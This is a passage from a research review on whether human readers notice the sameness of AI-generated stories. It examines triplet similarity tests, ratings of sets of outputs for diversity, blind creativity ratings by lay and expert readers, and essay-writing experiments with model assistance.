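The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 8, 9, 10 and 11 wins. An outcome at least this favorable to the models would happen by luck about 11 percent of the time.

The test also measures only relative similarity. Readers had to pick a candidate even when neither was much like the reference, so a 91.1 percent preference doesn't mean they found the models' stories alike. Their confidence scores don't show this either, because a reader can be sure that one story is closer to the reference than another even when both are quite unlike it.

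A model's story can be closer to each human story than any other human story is, without copying any of them. If four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, each is at least 2 away from the others, but a story at the center is only 1.41 away from all four. Readers would choose the central story as the closest match every time. D K and Hatzel suggest that leading models similarly converge on a generic "mean" narrative.

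### Whether style influenced the choices

The annotators were instructed to ignore writing style, setting, names, length and level of detail, but they may not have been able to. Hatzel and colleagues had used short plot summaries from Wikipedia, which leave out most of a work's style. D K and Hatzel used complete stories, so a reader who saw two polished AI stories next to an amateur's Reddit post might have matched the AI stories on their prose and believed that their plots were closer.

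In the earlier test, annotators marked which of the three aspects had influenced their decisions. Their agreement on these reasons was close to chance (alpha values of 0.05 to 0.11), partly because they marked theme in almost every case. People can still agree on which story is closer without agreeing on why, but we can't rule out from their stated reasons that style influenced them.

Qiu and colleagues' ratings give mixed evidence on whether readers can judge meaning separately from style. Similarity scores from a model that other researchers trained to compare writing style correlated with the judgments of meaning at 0.415, nearly the same as scores from ordinary embeddings. So either texts with similar style also tend to have similar meaning, or readers confuse the two. But when Qiu and colleagues gave unrelated answers the same layout, raters still scored them low for similarity of meaning.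 People can evidently ignore bullet points and headings when asked to, though a narrator's voice or the rhythm of the sentences is probably harder to ignore.

D K and Hatzel also compared the stories with software. In one method, GPT-5 reduced each story to its theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model compared these outlines without using the original prose. The results matched the human annotators' choices 82 percent of the time. When the story was by a model and the two candidates were by another model and a person, they matched 87.5 percent of the time. The plot outlines alone were therefore enough to predict most of the annotators' choices.

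This makes it unlikely that style explains the whole result, but it doesn't show that readers used only plot. If the models' stories resemble one another in both plot and prose, readers could make the same choice from either one. GPT-5 could also have described different stories in similar terms. A more convincing test would give human readers the outlines, or have one writer retell all the stories in the same style, and see if the 91.1 percent held up.

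### From 100 triplets to ten models

D K and Hatzel then used the automated outline method to repeat the comparison on a much larger scale, with 53,240 triplets covering all ten models and the human writers. When the reference came from a model and one candidate came from a person, the method picked the person's story as more similar to the reference only 9.2 to 16.8 percent of the time. For most of the larger models, it picked a story by the same model as the reference 80 to 90 percent of the time, though the figure for Kimi K2.5 was 73.9 percent.

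This larger test also supports the claim that was based on 11 triplets. When the reference was a human story, the software judged another person's story more similar to it than a model's in only 30.8 percent of comparisons. The design implies 880 such comparisons, but they aren't independent, because they reuse the same 88 human stories as references. On the original 11 triplets, the software agreed with the annotators 81.8 percent of the time.

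GPT-5 also judged complete stories directly, for three separate groups of models. It decided whether another person's story or a model's was closer to a human reference story. Among its most confident verdicts, it picked the person's story in 6.8 percent of cases for the leading commercial models and Kimi K2.5, 21.6 percent for mid-sized open models, and 50.0 percent for small OLMo models. D K and Hatzel conclude that larger and more heavily trained models come closer to the average human story, while the small models write stories altogether unlike people's.

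That conclusion needs some caution because the models in the three groups differ in more than size and training, and the confidence filter keeps the clearest cases. GPT-5 was also told to consider style, tone and setting before giving an overall verdict, while the human annotators were told to ignore style and setting. GPT-5's verdicts may therefore reflect a shared way of writing more than the human verdicts do.

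The small OLMo models are copies of OLMo 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. In the comparison of all ten models, stories from the copy with only supervised fine-tuning were the least similar to one another, at 62.6 percent. GPT-5 also gave them the lowest figure, 66.7 percent. It rated stories from the DPO and reinforcement learning copies as closely similar, both within each copy and between the two. This fits the metric evidence that preference tuning further narrows the range of stories. The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories, so the study can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

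The copies also responded differently to temperature. D K and Hatzel used a small model trained on GPT-5's verdicts to judge stories written at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the fine-tuned copy's similarity to itself from 99.2 to 76.9 percent, but hardly changed the figures for the two copies with further training. Even at the highest temperature, the fine-tuned copy's stories were seldom closer to a person's. In another test, D K and Hatzel gave each model all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and told it to write something as different as possible. Its stories still resembled other models' stories more than people's.

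No human readers checked these finer comparisons between training stages. The software agreed with people less often when neither candidate had an obvious connection to the reference. When a human wrote the reference and two different models wrote the candidates, the outline method matched the annotators only half the time, which is no better than chance. Small differences between models in the automated results may not be noticeable to readers.

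### The comparison that readers seldom get to make

People are fairly consistent at recognizing when two texts share a layout, and they can usually tell that one model's story is closer to another model's than to a person's. But in both studies, the researchers had found texts that answered the same request, put them side by side and told people what to compare. Each story triplet was meant to take about four minutes, a long time for some 750 words of fiction. No one in either study had to remember a text from an earlier screen.

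Someone who had asked an assistant for a story would need another AI story for the same prompt and a human one for contrast to make the comparison in D K and Hatzel's test. Few people have a reason to look for either. They could get the second AI story by regenerating the answer or asking another assistant, but they would still lack the human story that makes the resemblance noticeable.

Outside a study, the next AI story a person reads is likely to be about something else. D K and Hatzel also tested this case by having GPT-5 compare three stories written for three different prompts. When the reference story came from a model, GPT-5 still chose a model's story over a person's as more like the reference most of the time. But it chose the person's story in up to 31.9 percent of cases, compared with at most 3.9 percent when the prompts were the same. The likeness is harder to detect across different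 subjects even for software with all three stories available, and a human reader would have to notice it from memory.

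## Studies that ask people to rate whole sets of outputs

Someone who regenerates an answer a few times can see how much a model repeats itself without comparing it to human text. Set ratings recreate this situation by showing readers several texts that a system wrote for the same prompt. Some studies show readers two such sets and ask which is more varied. Most of these studies come from teams that have developed a way to make model outputs more diverse and want to know whether people can see the improvement they measured.

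### Whether people can judge variety

Readers' scores for variety are hard to check because there is usually no right answer to compare them with. Tevet and Berant addressed this by collecting sets whose variety they controlled. They had crowd workers write several replies to the same line of text, telling some to make the replies differ in content and others to keep the content similar. They encouraged everyone to vary the wording. One set of similar replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" contained "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more ways of saying that nothing had happened. A more varied set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?"

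Other people then scored the sets from 1 to 5. Their scores clearly separated the sets with varied content from the rest, far better than any metric in the study did. N-gram metrics did badly because the wording varied in both kinds of set. The study used metrics available in 2020, and newer ones may do better. People can evidently recognize the same content in different words, at least when the texts are short.

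How the question is asked also matters. Scoring a whole set worked better than scoring the similarity of every pair and averaging the results. People did less well when Tevet and Berant asked them to judge only the content or only the form of a set. Five short stories, which may run to more than 2,000 words, are also harder to keep in mind than five one-line replies.

### Training a model to write more varied stories

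In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Zahra Solati Dehkordi and Vasileios Lampos compare three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Their method, DIVLM, first trains the model on passages from 150 books, then uses reinforcement learning to reward groups of ten stories for covering many genres, styles and tones and for repeating few names. The other two methods, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) and Diversified DPO (DDPO), encourage a model to write answers whose embeddings are far apart.

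DDPO comes from *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), by Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos retrained it on their own data, so its results here may not hold for the models Chung and colleagues trained.

For each method, three readers scored 30 sets of five stories, one set per prompt, on scales from 1 to 5. The embedding distances in the table come from a larger sample of ten stories for each of 100 prompts.

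| Training method | Average embedding distance | Readers' diversity score | Readers' quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.823 | 4.006 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.950 | 1.794 |
| DIVLM | 0.226 | 3.872 | 4.017 |

DQO and DIVLM make the fairest comparison because readers rated their quality almost equally. DIVLM's sets scored about one point higher for diversity, so readers could see the added variety. DQO is a reasonable substitute for an ordinary aligned model, since its embedding distance is close to the 0.125 of the Llama model that had no extra training. Human-written stories for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297.

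Readers' ratings did not match the metric for DDPO. It had the greatest embedding distance of the three, 75 percent above DQO's, but readers rated it only 0.13 points higher than DQO for diversity. Automatic checks found that fewer than 2 percent of its stories were complete and that about 60 percent contained text outside the story, such as remarks to the user. A limit of 700 tokens per story probably cut many of them short.

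Solati Dehkordi and Lampos note that their diversity score, which an AI judge calculates from genre, style, tone and names, ranks the three methods in the same order as the readers did. This is weak support for the score, because a random ranking of three methods would match the readers' one time in six. They also don't say who the readers were or how well the readers agreed with each other.

In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) found a smaller difference in perceived diversity. Their method teaches an aligned model to write more like its base model in places. To make training examples, they have the two models write a text together, with the base model supplying words where many continuations are plausible. They then put markers around the base model's passages, and the aligned model learns to insert these markers itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the average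 embedding distance from 0.309 to 0.458 and the Vendi score from 2.9 to 4.7, though two of the six metrics in the main comparison moved the other way.

Three students with backgrounds in language technology then compared the retrained model with the ordinary aligned one. For each of 50 prompts, they saw two unlabeled sets side by side, each with five stories of five sentences. They judged the retrained model's set more diverse in 57.4 percent of comparisons and more creative in 70.3 percent. Only the creativity result was statistically significant.

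The diversity result is too uncertain to show that readers missed the extra variety. If two systems were equally varied, one or the other would still win at least 29 of 50 comparisons (58 percent) by chance about a third of the time. A system would need 33 wins to pass the usual 5 percent threshold, and even if readers preferred it 60 percent of the time, it would reach 33 only about one time in four. The metric scores also come from other prompts that allowed longer stories, so the sets that the students read may have differed less in variety than the scores suggest.

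One prompt asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday. All five stories by the ordinary model begin with the narrator waking up, four of them "to an eerie silence". Only two of the retrained model's stories begin with the narrator waking up, and one of these uses the same phrase. A reader who saw both sets together would almost certainly notice the repeated opening, but might still feel that ten stories with the same premise have much the same plot.

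This may be one reason why the students agreed less about diversity than about creativity. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 0.417 for diversity and 0.720 for creativity. If two people would agree half the time by chance, they made the same choice in about 71 percent of cases for diversity and 86 percent for creativity. Sahu and colleagues suggest that some readers look mainly at wording when they judge diversity, while others look at structure or meaning. Agreement on quality was worse than chance, at −0.167, so the team dropped quality from the human results. All three values come from only 14 prompts.

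The stronger result for creativity doesn't show that the students noticed more variety. Sahu and colleagues treat creativity as a mixture of diversity and quality, and a student could prefer a set because one or two of its stories were surprising.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Changing the prompt can also make a model's answers more varied. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". In their account, a plain request produces the model's most typical joke and a request for five jokes produces a typical list, but asking for probabilities as well leads the model to approximate the wider spread of jokes it learned before preference tuning.

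They tested this with participants recruited through the website Prolific. For each type of text, 30 people rated 90 pairs of outputs on ten topics, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The raters saw pairs rather than complete sets, but averaging over many pairs gives each method a score for variety. The embedding scores below are average distances, in percent, calculated over a larger group of prompts and models.

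| Type of text | Measure | Plain request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Embedding score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Readers' score (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | Embedding score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Readers' score (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Embedding score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Readers' score (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

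Readers found the answers more varied with verbalized sampling for all three types of text, but changes in the embedding score did not reliably predict how much difference they noticed. Asking for a simple list raised the embedding score for stories by a third, while readers' ratings barely changed. For jokes, where readers can quickly tell whether two punchlines are the same, the list alone produced nearly all of the improvement they saw.

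The paper's most striking example of repetition comes from a plain request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three attempts all continued with "Elara vanished" and then said her side of the bed was cold. But readers gave stories from plain requests an average rating of 2.74, closer to "somewhat dissimilar" than to "somewhat similar", so near-copies like these can't have been typical of the pairs they read. Agreement between readers was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) and moderate for poems (0.54).

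### When bad writing lowers the score for variety

The low diversity score for DDPO fits the bias against badly written sets that Tevet and Berant saw in their pilot tests. The score has at least two possible explanations. The readers may have noticed that the stories were different but been reluctant to give a high score to a set they disliked. Or the stories may have broken off before they had enough plot to compare. The readers failed to see the variety only in the second case, and a single score isn't enough to distinguish the two.

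Poor quality doesn't always have this effect. Park, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation*, had seven students rate sets of five stories from 13 systems, most of which differed only in how the software chose each token. Average diversity scores ranged from 1.10 to 3.48 out of 5. The team's own method, which penalizes tokens that would make a story resemble earlier ones, scored highest. A variant wrote much less coherent text, scoring 2.24 out of 5 for language compared with 3.06, but still scored 3.33 for diversity. The instructions defined diversity as fundamental differences between the stories, beyond changes of name or theme, which may have helped the students judge diversity separately from language quality.

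In the same study, top-k sampling, a standard method that chooses among only the k likeliest tokens, scored 3.38. Over 21 ratings, the winning method received two more points in total. Yet when Park and colleagues had an AI judge score the diversity of stories that the model Mistral 7B wrote with each method, top-k scored 22.60 and the winning method 65.40. The readers saw only three sets from each method, so they could have missed a real difference, but a difference as large as the judge's scores suggest should have been easier to see.

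Researchers disagree about what to do when quality affects a diversity score. Tevet and Berant had people rate the quality of one response, then told them to ignore quality when they judged the set. This assumes that people can ignore quality on request, which the same study gives some reason to doubt, since people had trouble judging content and form separately. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used ratings from a language model instead, partly because human ratings mix up quality and variety. Model ratings may be useful for testing metrics, but they can't show what human readers notice.

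Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest the opposite, which is to make automatic diversity scores depend on quality so that they match human judgments more closely. Their training method already does something similar. Each story gets a quality score based on whether it follows the prompt, is complete and contains no outside commentary, and the reward is:

reward = quality, if quality is below 2/3

reward = quality + diversity, otherwise

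A story that fails one of the three checks still earns a reward for diversity, but a story that fails two does not. Anyone using these checks in a metric would also have to decide how to treat the rejected stories. Suppose only two stories in a set of five are good enough, and every pair has an embedding distance of 0.6. If the metric drops the bad stories, one pair remains and the average is still 0.6. If the metric counts every pair with a bad story as zero, the average over all ten pairs falls to 0.06. Shypula and colleagues similarly count failed programs against a model in their measure of effective diversity.

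The proposal assumes that readers are right to mark down a varied set of bad stories. That makes sense for someone choosing a writing tool, who has no use for five different broken stories. The proposal also assumes that people agree on what is good enough. They probably do when a story stops mid-sentence, but the students in the study by Sahu and colleagues couldn't agree on which of two readable sets was better. A metric adjusted in this way could also predict readers' scores very well without showing whether they had noticed the variety.

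### The missing comparison with base models

In all four studies of new methods, the team's own method came first. Three of the panels had three to seven readers, and two consisted of students, who may be better than most people at spotting a model's habits. None of the four studies asked people to compare a base model with its aligned version, which would be the most direct test of whether readers notice the drop in diversity that metrics find after alignment.

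The measured difference can be very large. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, took ten answers per prompt from the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B and grouped those that meant the same thing. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 groups on average and the aligned model's into 2.58.

But the base model's answers were far worse, with an average quality score of 1.28 from a reward model, compared with 7.62. Readers might give them little credit for variety, as they did with DDPO's stories. Wang and colleagues report that human evaluations support the gains of their own method, which combines the two models as it writes, but the quality gap would still complicate a direct comparison between the two models.

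A fairer test would compare versions of a model from later stages of training, when all of them can write readable text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) examines fiction from one family of models at four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. If readers rated sets of outputs from before and after DPO, their ratings could show whether preference tuning makes a difference readers can see, with a smaller gap in quality between the sets.

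The poems in the study by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how large that difference might be. With plain requests, Tülu 3's embedding score was 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. Their human study had a similar gap, between 21.9 percent with verbalized sampling and 11.4 percent with plain requests, and the readers' score fell from 2.39 to 1.90. If the same relation holds for Tülu 3, readers who compare its poems in pairs should score them about half a point lower after DPO, on a four-point scale. The estimate would be much less reliable for stories, since readers saw almost no difference when a simple list raised the embedding score by a third.

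## Blind ratings of single stories by lay and expert readers

In most studies of how people judge AI fiction, readers rate single stories rather than sets, without knowing who wrote them. They can judge a story's originality only against other plots they remember, so two readers who have read different things may give the same story very different scores.

### Sixty people and sixty models

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected very short stories from 60 people and 60 aligned models. Each had at most five sentences to build a creative story around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions also gave the most obvious plot as one to avoid. The study used four sets of cue words, and 431 stories remained after the team removed those that were too short or too long.

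The team measured the embedding distance between each story and the others with the same cue words. The human stories were further apart and covered more themes. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, which numbered at most 240, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

People also scored higher on two metrics called novelty and surprise, but these look inside a single story. Surprise depends on how far the meaning moves from one sentence to the next. Novelty starts from the average distance in meaning between a story's main words (D_story) and compares it with the same average for the whole collection (D_all):

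novelty = 2 × |D_story − D_all|

If the collection's average is 0.6, a story with an average of 0.5 and one with an average of 0.7 both score 0.2. The formula doesn't measure whether another story has the same plot.

Two experts, both graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, scored all 431 stories from 1 to 5. On creativity, they gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33. A separate group of 96 lay readers scored 273 of the stories, with five readers per story, and found the AI stories more creative, giving them an average of 3.65 against 2.45 for the human stories. They also rated the AI stories as more original, at 3.47 against 2.48, so they weren't just rewarding polish, unless it raised both ratings.

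Such scores reveal little about how similar two stories are. Among the AI stories for those cue words, the ones the experts rated most and least creative both have a heroine with stamps that each hold a feeling. In the top-rated story, emotions are illegal, and Olivia finds the stamps and sticks "Love" on her forehead. In the lowest-rated one, emotions are tangible, and Lila collects the stamps and puts "Joy" on a letter to her grandmother.

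### Do lay readers reward complexity?

Ismayilzada and colleagues argue that lay readers mistake complicated language for creativity. They used regression, which estimates how a rating changes with one property of a story when the others stay the same. Lay ratings rose with the number of different words in a story (a coefficient of 0.37) and fell with its distance from the other stories (−0.32). Expert ratings rose with that distance (0.56) and had no clear relation to the number of different words (0.03). They also had no clear relation to the novelty metric (−0.03), so the experts agreed with the metrics only partly.

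The account is plausible, but the regression can't establish it because it pools human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote each one. The AI stories were longer and more alike, so if lay readers preferred them for another reason, such as their solemn tone, the coefficients would be much the same, and if experts disliked that tone, theirs would be the opposite. Running the regression on the AI stories alone would be a better test. The number of different words in a five-sentence story also depends heavily on its length, so lay readers may just have rated longer stories higher.

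Some lay readers did notice the formula. When the team asked how they guessed which stories came from a machine, some mentioned a "formulaic format", "lots of pointless adjectives" and repeated phrases like "once upon a time". Lay readers guessed correctly 81 percent of the time, and experts 94 percent. Yet on average, lay readers found the AI stories more creative.

The groups also differed in how many stories they read, which may matter more than training for the question of sameness. Each lay reader scored about 14 stories (273 × 5 ÷ 96). Each expert scored 431, roughly 30 times as many, with more than 100 for each set of cue words. By the end, the experts had read "in the heart of the" or "in the heart of a" 53 times in the AI stories alone. Their scores are nominally for single stories, but they had read nearly the whole set.

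### When readers see no difference in novelty

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found almost no gap between readers' ratings of human and AI stories. They took 100 human stories from a collection of posts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. The 115 readers ranged from professors to people with no academic connection. They chose how many stories to rate, and rated about four each on average.

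The average novelty score was 3.03 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.18 for the AI ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.293). The average originality scores were 3.13 and 3.18. The standard errors give a rough 95 percent interval of −0.10 to 0.40 for the AI stories' advantage in novelty, so these readers probably didn't see the human stories as noticeably more novel.

But the readers had little chance to notice repetition. Every AI story answered a different prompt, and someone who read four stories may have seen only two by a model. The human writers were forum users rather than professionals. Of the readers, 91 percent were native Italian speakers who could choose to read machine translations, and translation may have removed some of the differences in style.

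The team also compared the readers' scores with seven automatic metrics. Most of the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the Creativity Index, which was designed to measure creativity, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. These results are limited evidence against diversity metrics in general, because five of the seven measure variation within a single text. One averages the embedding distance between a story's sentences, another measures its range of vocabulary, and three measure how often sequences of parts of speech repeat. These five scores would not change if a model gave the same story to a hundred people.

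The other two metrics do use information from outside the story, but neither compares the stories with one another. The Creativity Index searches web text for matching runs of words, and perplexity measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model. Tutone and colleagues therefore give good reason not to substitute these metrics for readers' opinions of a story, but we can learn little from their result about whether embedding similarity between stories matches readers' sense of which stories are alike. With only 2.21 ratings per story, the average ratings are also noisy, which pulls every correlation toward zero.

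### Higher creativity scores with less variety

Another experiment had readers rate the creativity of stories and used embeddings to measure how similar the stories were to each other. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story along a chain of six contributors. The first planned the story, the second wrote it, and the other four took it through two rounds of review and revision. In some chains the contributors were six different people, and in others they were separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

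Each of 227 people without special training scored eight stories from 1 to 7. The all-AI stories averaged 5.10 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. Diversity, calculated as one minus the average embedding similarity to other stories for the same prompt, was 0.19 for the all-AI stories and 0.53 for the all-human ones. Li and colleagues asked the models for stories about as long as people's and adjusted the creativity ratings for length, so the raters weren't simply rewarding longer stories this time.

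In one pair of all-AI chains, both stories were about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Few raters could have noticed this kind of similarity, because the all-AI stories made up 72 of the 427 in the pool and were spread over four prompts. A typical rater therefore saw one or two of them, and most raters never saw two for the same prompt.

In other chains, a person wrote the plan and the model did the remaining steps. The final stories had a diversity of 0.36, far above the all-AI level, but their creativity ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the all-AI stories. If readers of single stories could sense how much each one resembled the others in its set, they should have rated these stories higher. With 24 chains of each kind, the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

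The table puts the four groups of readers together. The last row uses a seven-point scale and the others a five-point scale.

| Readers | Stories per reader | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, cue-word stories | 431 | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 lay readers, cue-word stories | About 14 | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| 115 mixed readers, Reddit prompts | About 4 | 3.16 | 3.27 |
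| 227 lay readers, writing chains | 8 | 4.35 | 5.10 |

Only the experts, who had read hundreds of the stories, clearly preferred the human ones. Four groups are too few to treat this as a trend, and the groups differ in many other ways.

### Reader profiles and the stories behind them

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, explain the conflicting results by differences in what readers value. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 properties of each story, such as sentence length, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. Their basic idea is that a reader's opinion of a story is a weighted sum:

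reader's score = (weight 1 × property 1) + (weight 2 × property 2) + ...

In an invented example, an AI story scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for thematic range, and a human story scores 0.5 and 0.8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.8 and thematic range a weight of 0.2 rates the AI story 0.80 and the human story 0.56. A reader with the opposite weights rates them 0.50 and 0.74. The two readers prefer different stories, though each has judged consistently.

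Marco and colleagues trained a more flexible model for each reader to predict which story in a pair that reader would prefer, then extracted the importance of each property. The readers fell into two clusters, which the software found without data on who was an expert. One consisted mostly of lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other consisted mostly of critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone.

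But the lay readers and the experts had read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers and preferred the model's 57.6 percent of the time. In another, critics and writers compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* and preferred the AI story 2.2 percent of the time. Some of that gap surely comes from the difference in human writers. The same problem affects the clusters. A property can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories that the reader saw, so people who judged the same stories could end up with similar profiles for that reason alone.

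None of the 17 properties compares a story with others by the same model either. The profiles can help explain why someone likes an AI story, but a story's score wouldn't change if the model's other stories had the same plot.

### Trained readers of Japanese fiction

Literary training doesn't always produce a strong preference for human writing. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) recruited 58 people for their background in Japanese literature or creative writing and gave them the first halves of 25 stories by human authors. For each story, the participants ranked four endings from best to worst. The story's author wrote one ending, ChatGPT-4 wrote one from a bare request and another from detailed instructions, and the author and ChatGPT-4 wrote the fourth together.

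Endings earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for fourth, so a type of ending with an average rank would total 137.5 points over the 25 stories. The collaborative endings averaged 145.0, the authors' own 139.6, those from detailed instructions 134.6 and those from a bare request 130.7. Only the difference between the collaborative and bare-request endings was clearly significant. These results aren't directly comparable with ratings of whole stories, because the readers ranked short endings side by side and all four continued a human opening, which probably gave the model a voice and a plot to follow.

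Asano and Bastos put more weight on the spread of the scores and describe the effect of AI as a reduction in variance. Readers disagreed most about the authors' own endings and least about the collaborative ones, which few people loved or hated. This convergence in ratings doesn't show that readers found the collaborative endings alike.

The evidence on originality comes from two later focus groups with seven participants in total. They described the collaborative endings as polished and safe but unoriginal, and criticized the purely AI endings for formulaic expressions. Each participant had already ranked 100 endings, 75 of which involved ChatGPT-4. The ranking task did not include a question about originality, so it is unknown whether the other 51 readers would have agreed.

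### Why experts and lay readers might disagree

Lay and expert readers differ even when they judge the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts blind. When the AI text came from ordinary prompting, the trained readers favored the human excerpt for writing quality, with roughly eightfold odds of choosing it, while the general readers leaned toward the AI one. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers), so their average preference doesn't represent a taste most of them share.

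One possible reason for the gap is that experts have read more fiction. Someone who has read many stories about mysterious antique shops knows that another one isn't original, whoever wrote it, while a lay reader may be seeing the idea for the first time. But experts don't necessarily reward rarity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), AI passages with unusual word sequences often made less sense in context to experts who read them closely.

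Taste also affects ratings, because two readers can agree that a story is familiar and sentimental but disagree about whether that's a fault. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models produce kitsch because of how developers train them, which would explain how AI stories can get high ratings and still seem hollow. Readers in the study found AI stories kitschier than human ones after the researchers accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch". This explanation also fits the lay readers who called AI stories formulaic.

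Another possible explanation is that experts have seen more AI text. Someone who has read fifty AI stories may score the next one lower because its opening is familiar, even though they would have liked the same story if they had read it first. They may also recognize a machine's style and mark the story down for that. This explanation is the most directly about sameness, but few studies measure readers' prior exposure to AI text. Marco and colleagues list it among the influences they couldn't account for.

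*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7 percent of comparisons. After researchers fine-tuned the models on high-quality books, the share of comparisons in which readers preferred human writing fell by 44.9 percentage points among experts but only 12.9 among lay readers. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate language that experts had relied on. Experts could have objected to those habits because they knew them from other fiction, disliked them, or associated them with AI.

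### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give everyone the same stories and control how much AI text each person had read beforehand. They could recruit readers with and without literary training who had little experience of AI writing. Such readers exist at least among the untrained, since 25 of the 115 readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues had never used a language model. The researchers would then randomly assign half of each group to read thirty AI stories first, and the other half to read thirty human stories for the same prompts.

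Everyone would then rate the same new stories, matched for length. Some of the human stories should have stock plots and some of the AI stories unusual ones, so that a reader who objects to clichés doesn't look like one who objects to AI. Readers would separately rate how common each plot seemed and how much they liked the story. They would wait until the end to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each story.

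| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Wider reading | Trained readers recognize stock plots by people and models alike; untrained readers often don't |
| Different taste | Both groups agree on which plots are common, but trained readers like them less |
| Exposure to AI text | The groups differ little after thirty human stories, and both score AI stories lower after thirty AI ones |

The questions would need careful wording and timing. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) found that 115 crowd readers' creativity ratings, and how well they agreed, changed substantially when they reflected on a story after giving a first impression. If untrained readers moved toward the experts' scores after reflection, part of the gap would be due to attention. A single question about creativity wouldn't be enough, because, as *Narrative Flattening* points out, an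 overall rating can't show whether a story seems flat because of its topics, its emotional range or its style.

An easier test may already be possible with the 431 cue-word stories. If Ismayilzada and colleagues recorded the order in which their two experts read them, anyone with the data could check whether scores for AI stories fell over time while scores for human stories held steady. That pattern would suggest that the experts learned to see the sameness during the study. If the AI stories scored just as badly among the first twenty read, the experts must have had a low opinion of them from the start.

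## Experiments on writing with AI help

Many people who write with a language model choose the topic, accept only some of the model's suggestions, and rewrite what they don't like. These choices should make their texts more varied than texts that a model writes alone. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how much of that variety remains, and some have also had readers rate the texts.

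### Essays written with two kinds of model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience through the freelance site Upwork. In each session, a writer produced three essays of around 300 words: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Each essay was on a different topic, such as the most important things students learn at school. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The team collected 100 essays of each type, ten per topic. The models supplied about a third of the text in the assisted essays.

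Padmakumar and He compared the essays' content by having another model reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measuring the overlap between lists on the same topic with ROUGE-L. The average was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. If two lists had 100 words each, their longest shared sequence would be about 15.4 words for essays written alone and 16.6 with InstructGPT. Padmakumar and He didn't ask readers whether they could see a difference, but someone comparing two essays is unlikely to notice one extra shared word in a hundred.

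Repeated phrases would be easier to notice. "Keep up with the news" and "keeping up with the news" appeared 13 times in the essays people wrote alone and 23 times in those written with InstructGPT. Each group had only ten essays on each topic, so a teacher marking them together might well spot the phrase, though it probably came from the question.

The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could tell which text people had typed and which the model had supplied. The phrases that people typed themselves were no more repetitive with a model's help than without it. The extra repetition came from the text that InstructGPT supplied. Its five suggestions for the same passage had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. So people didn't start to write like the model within a single session.

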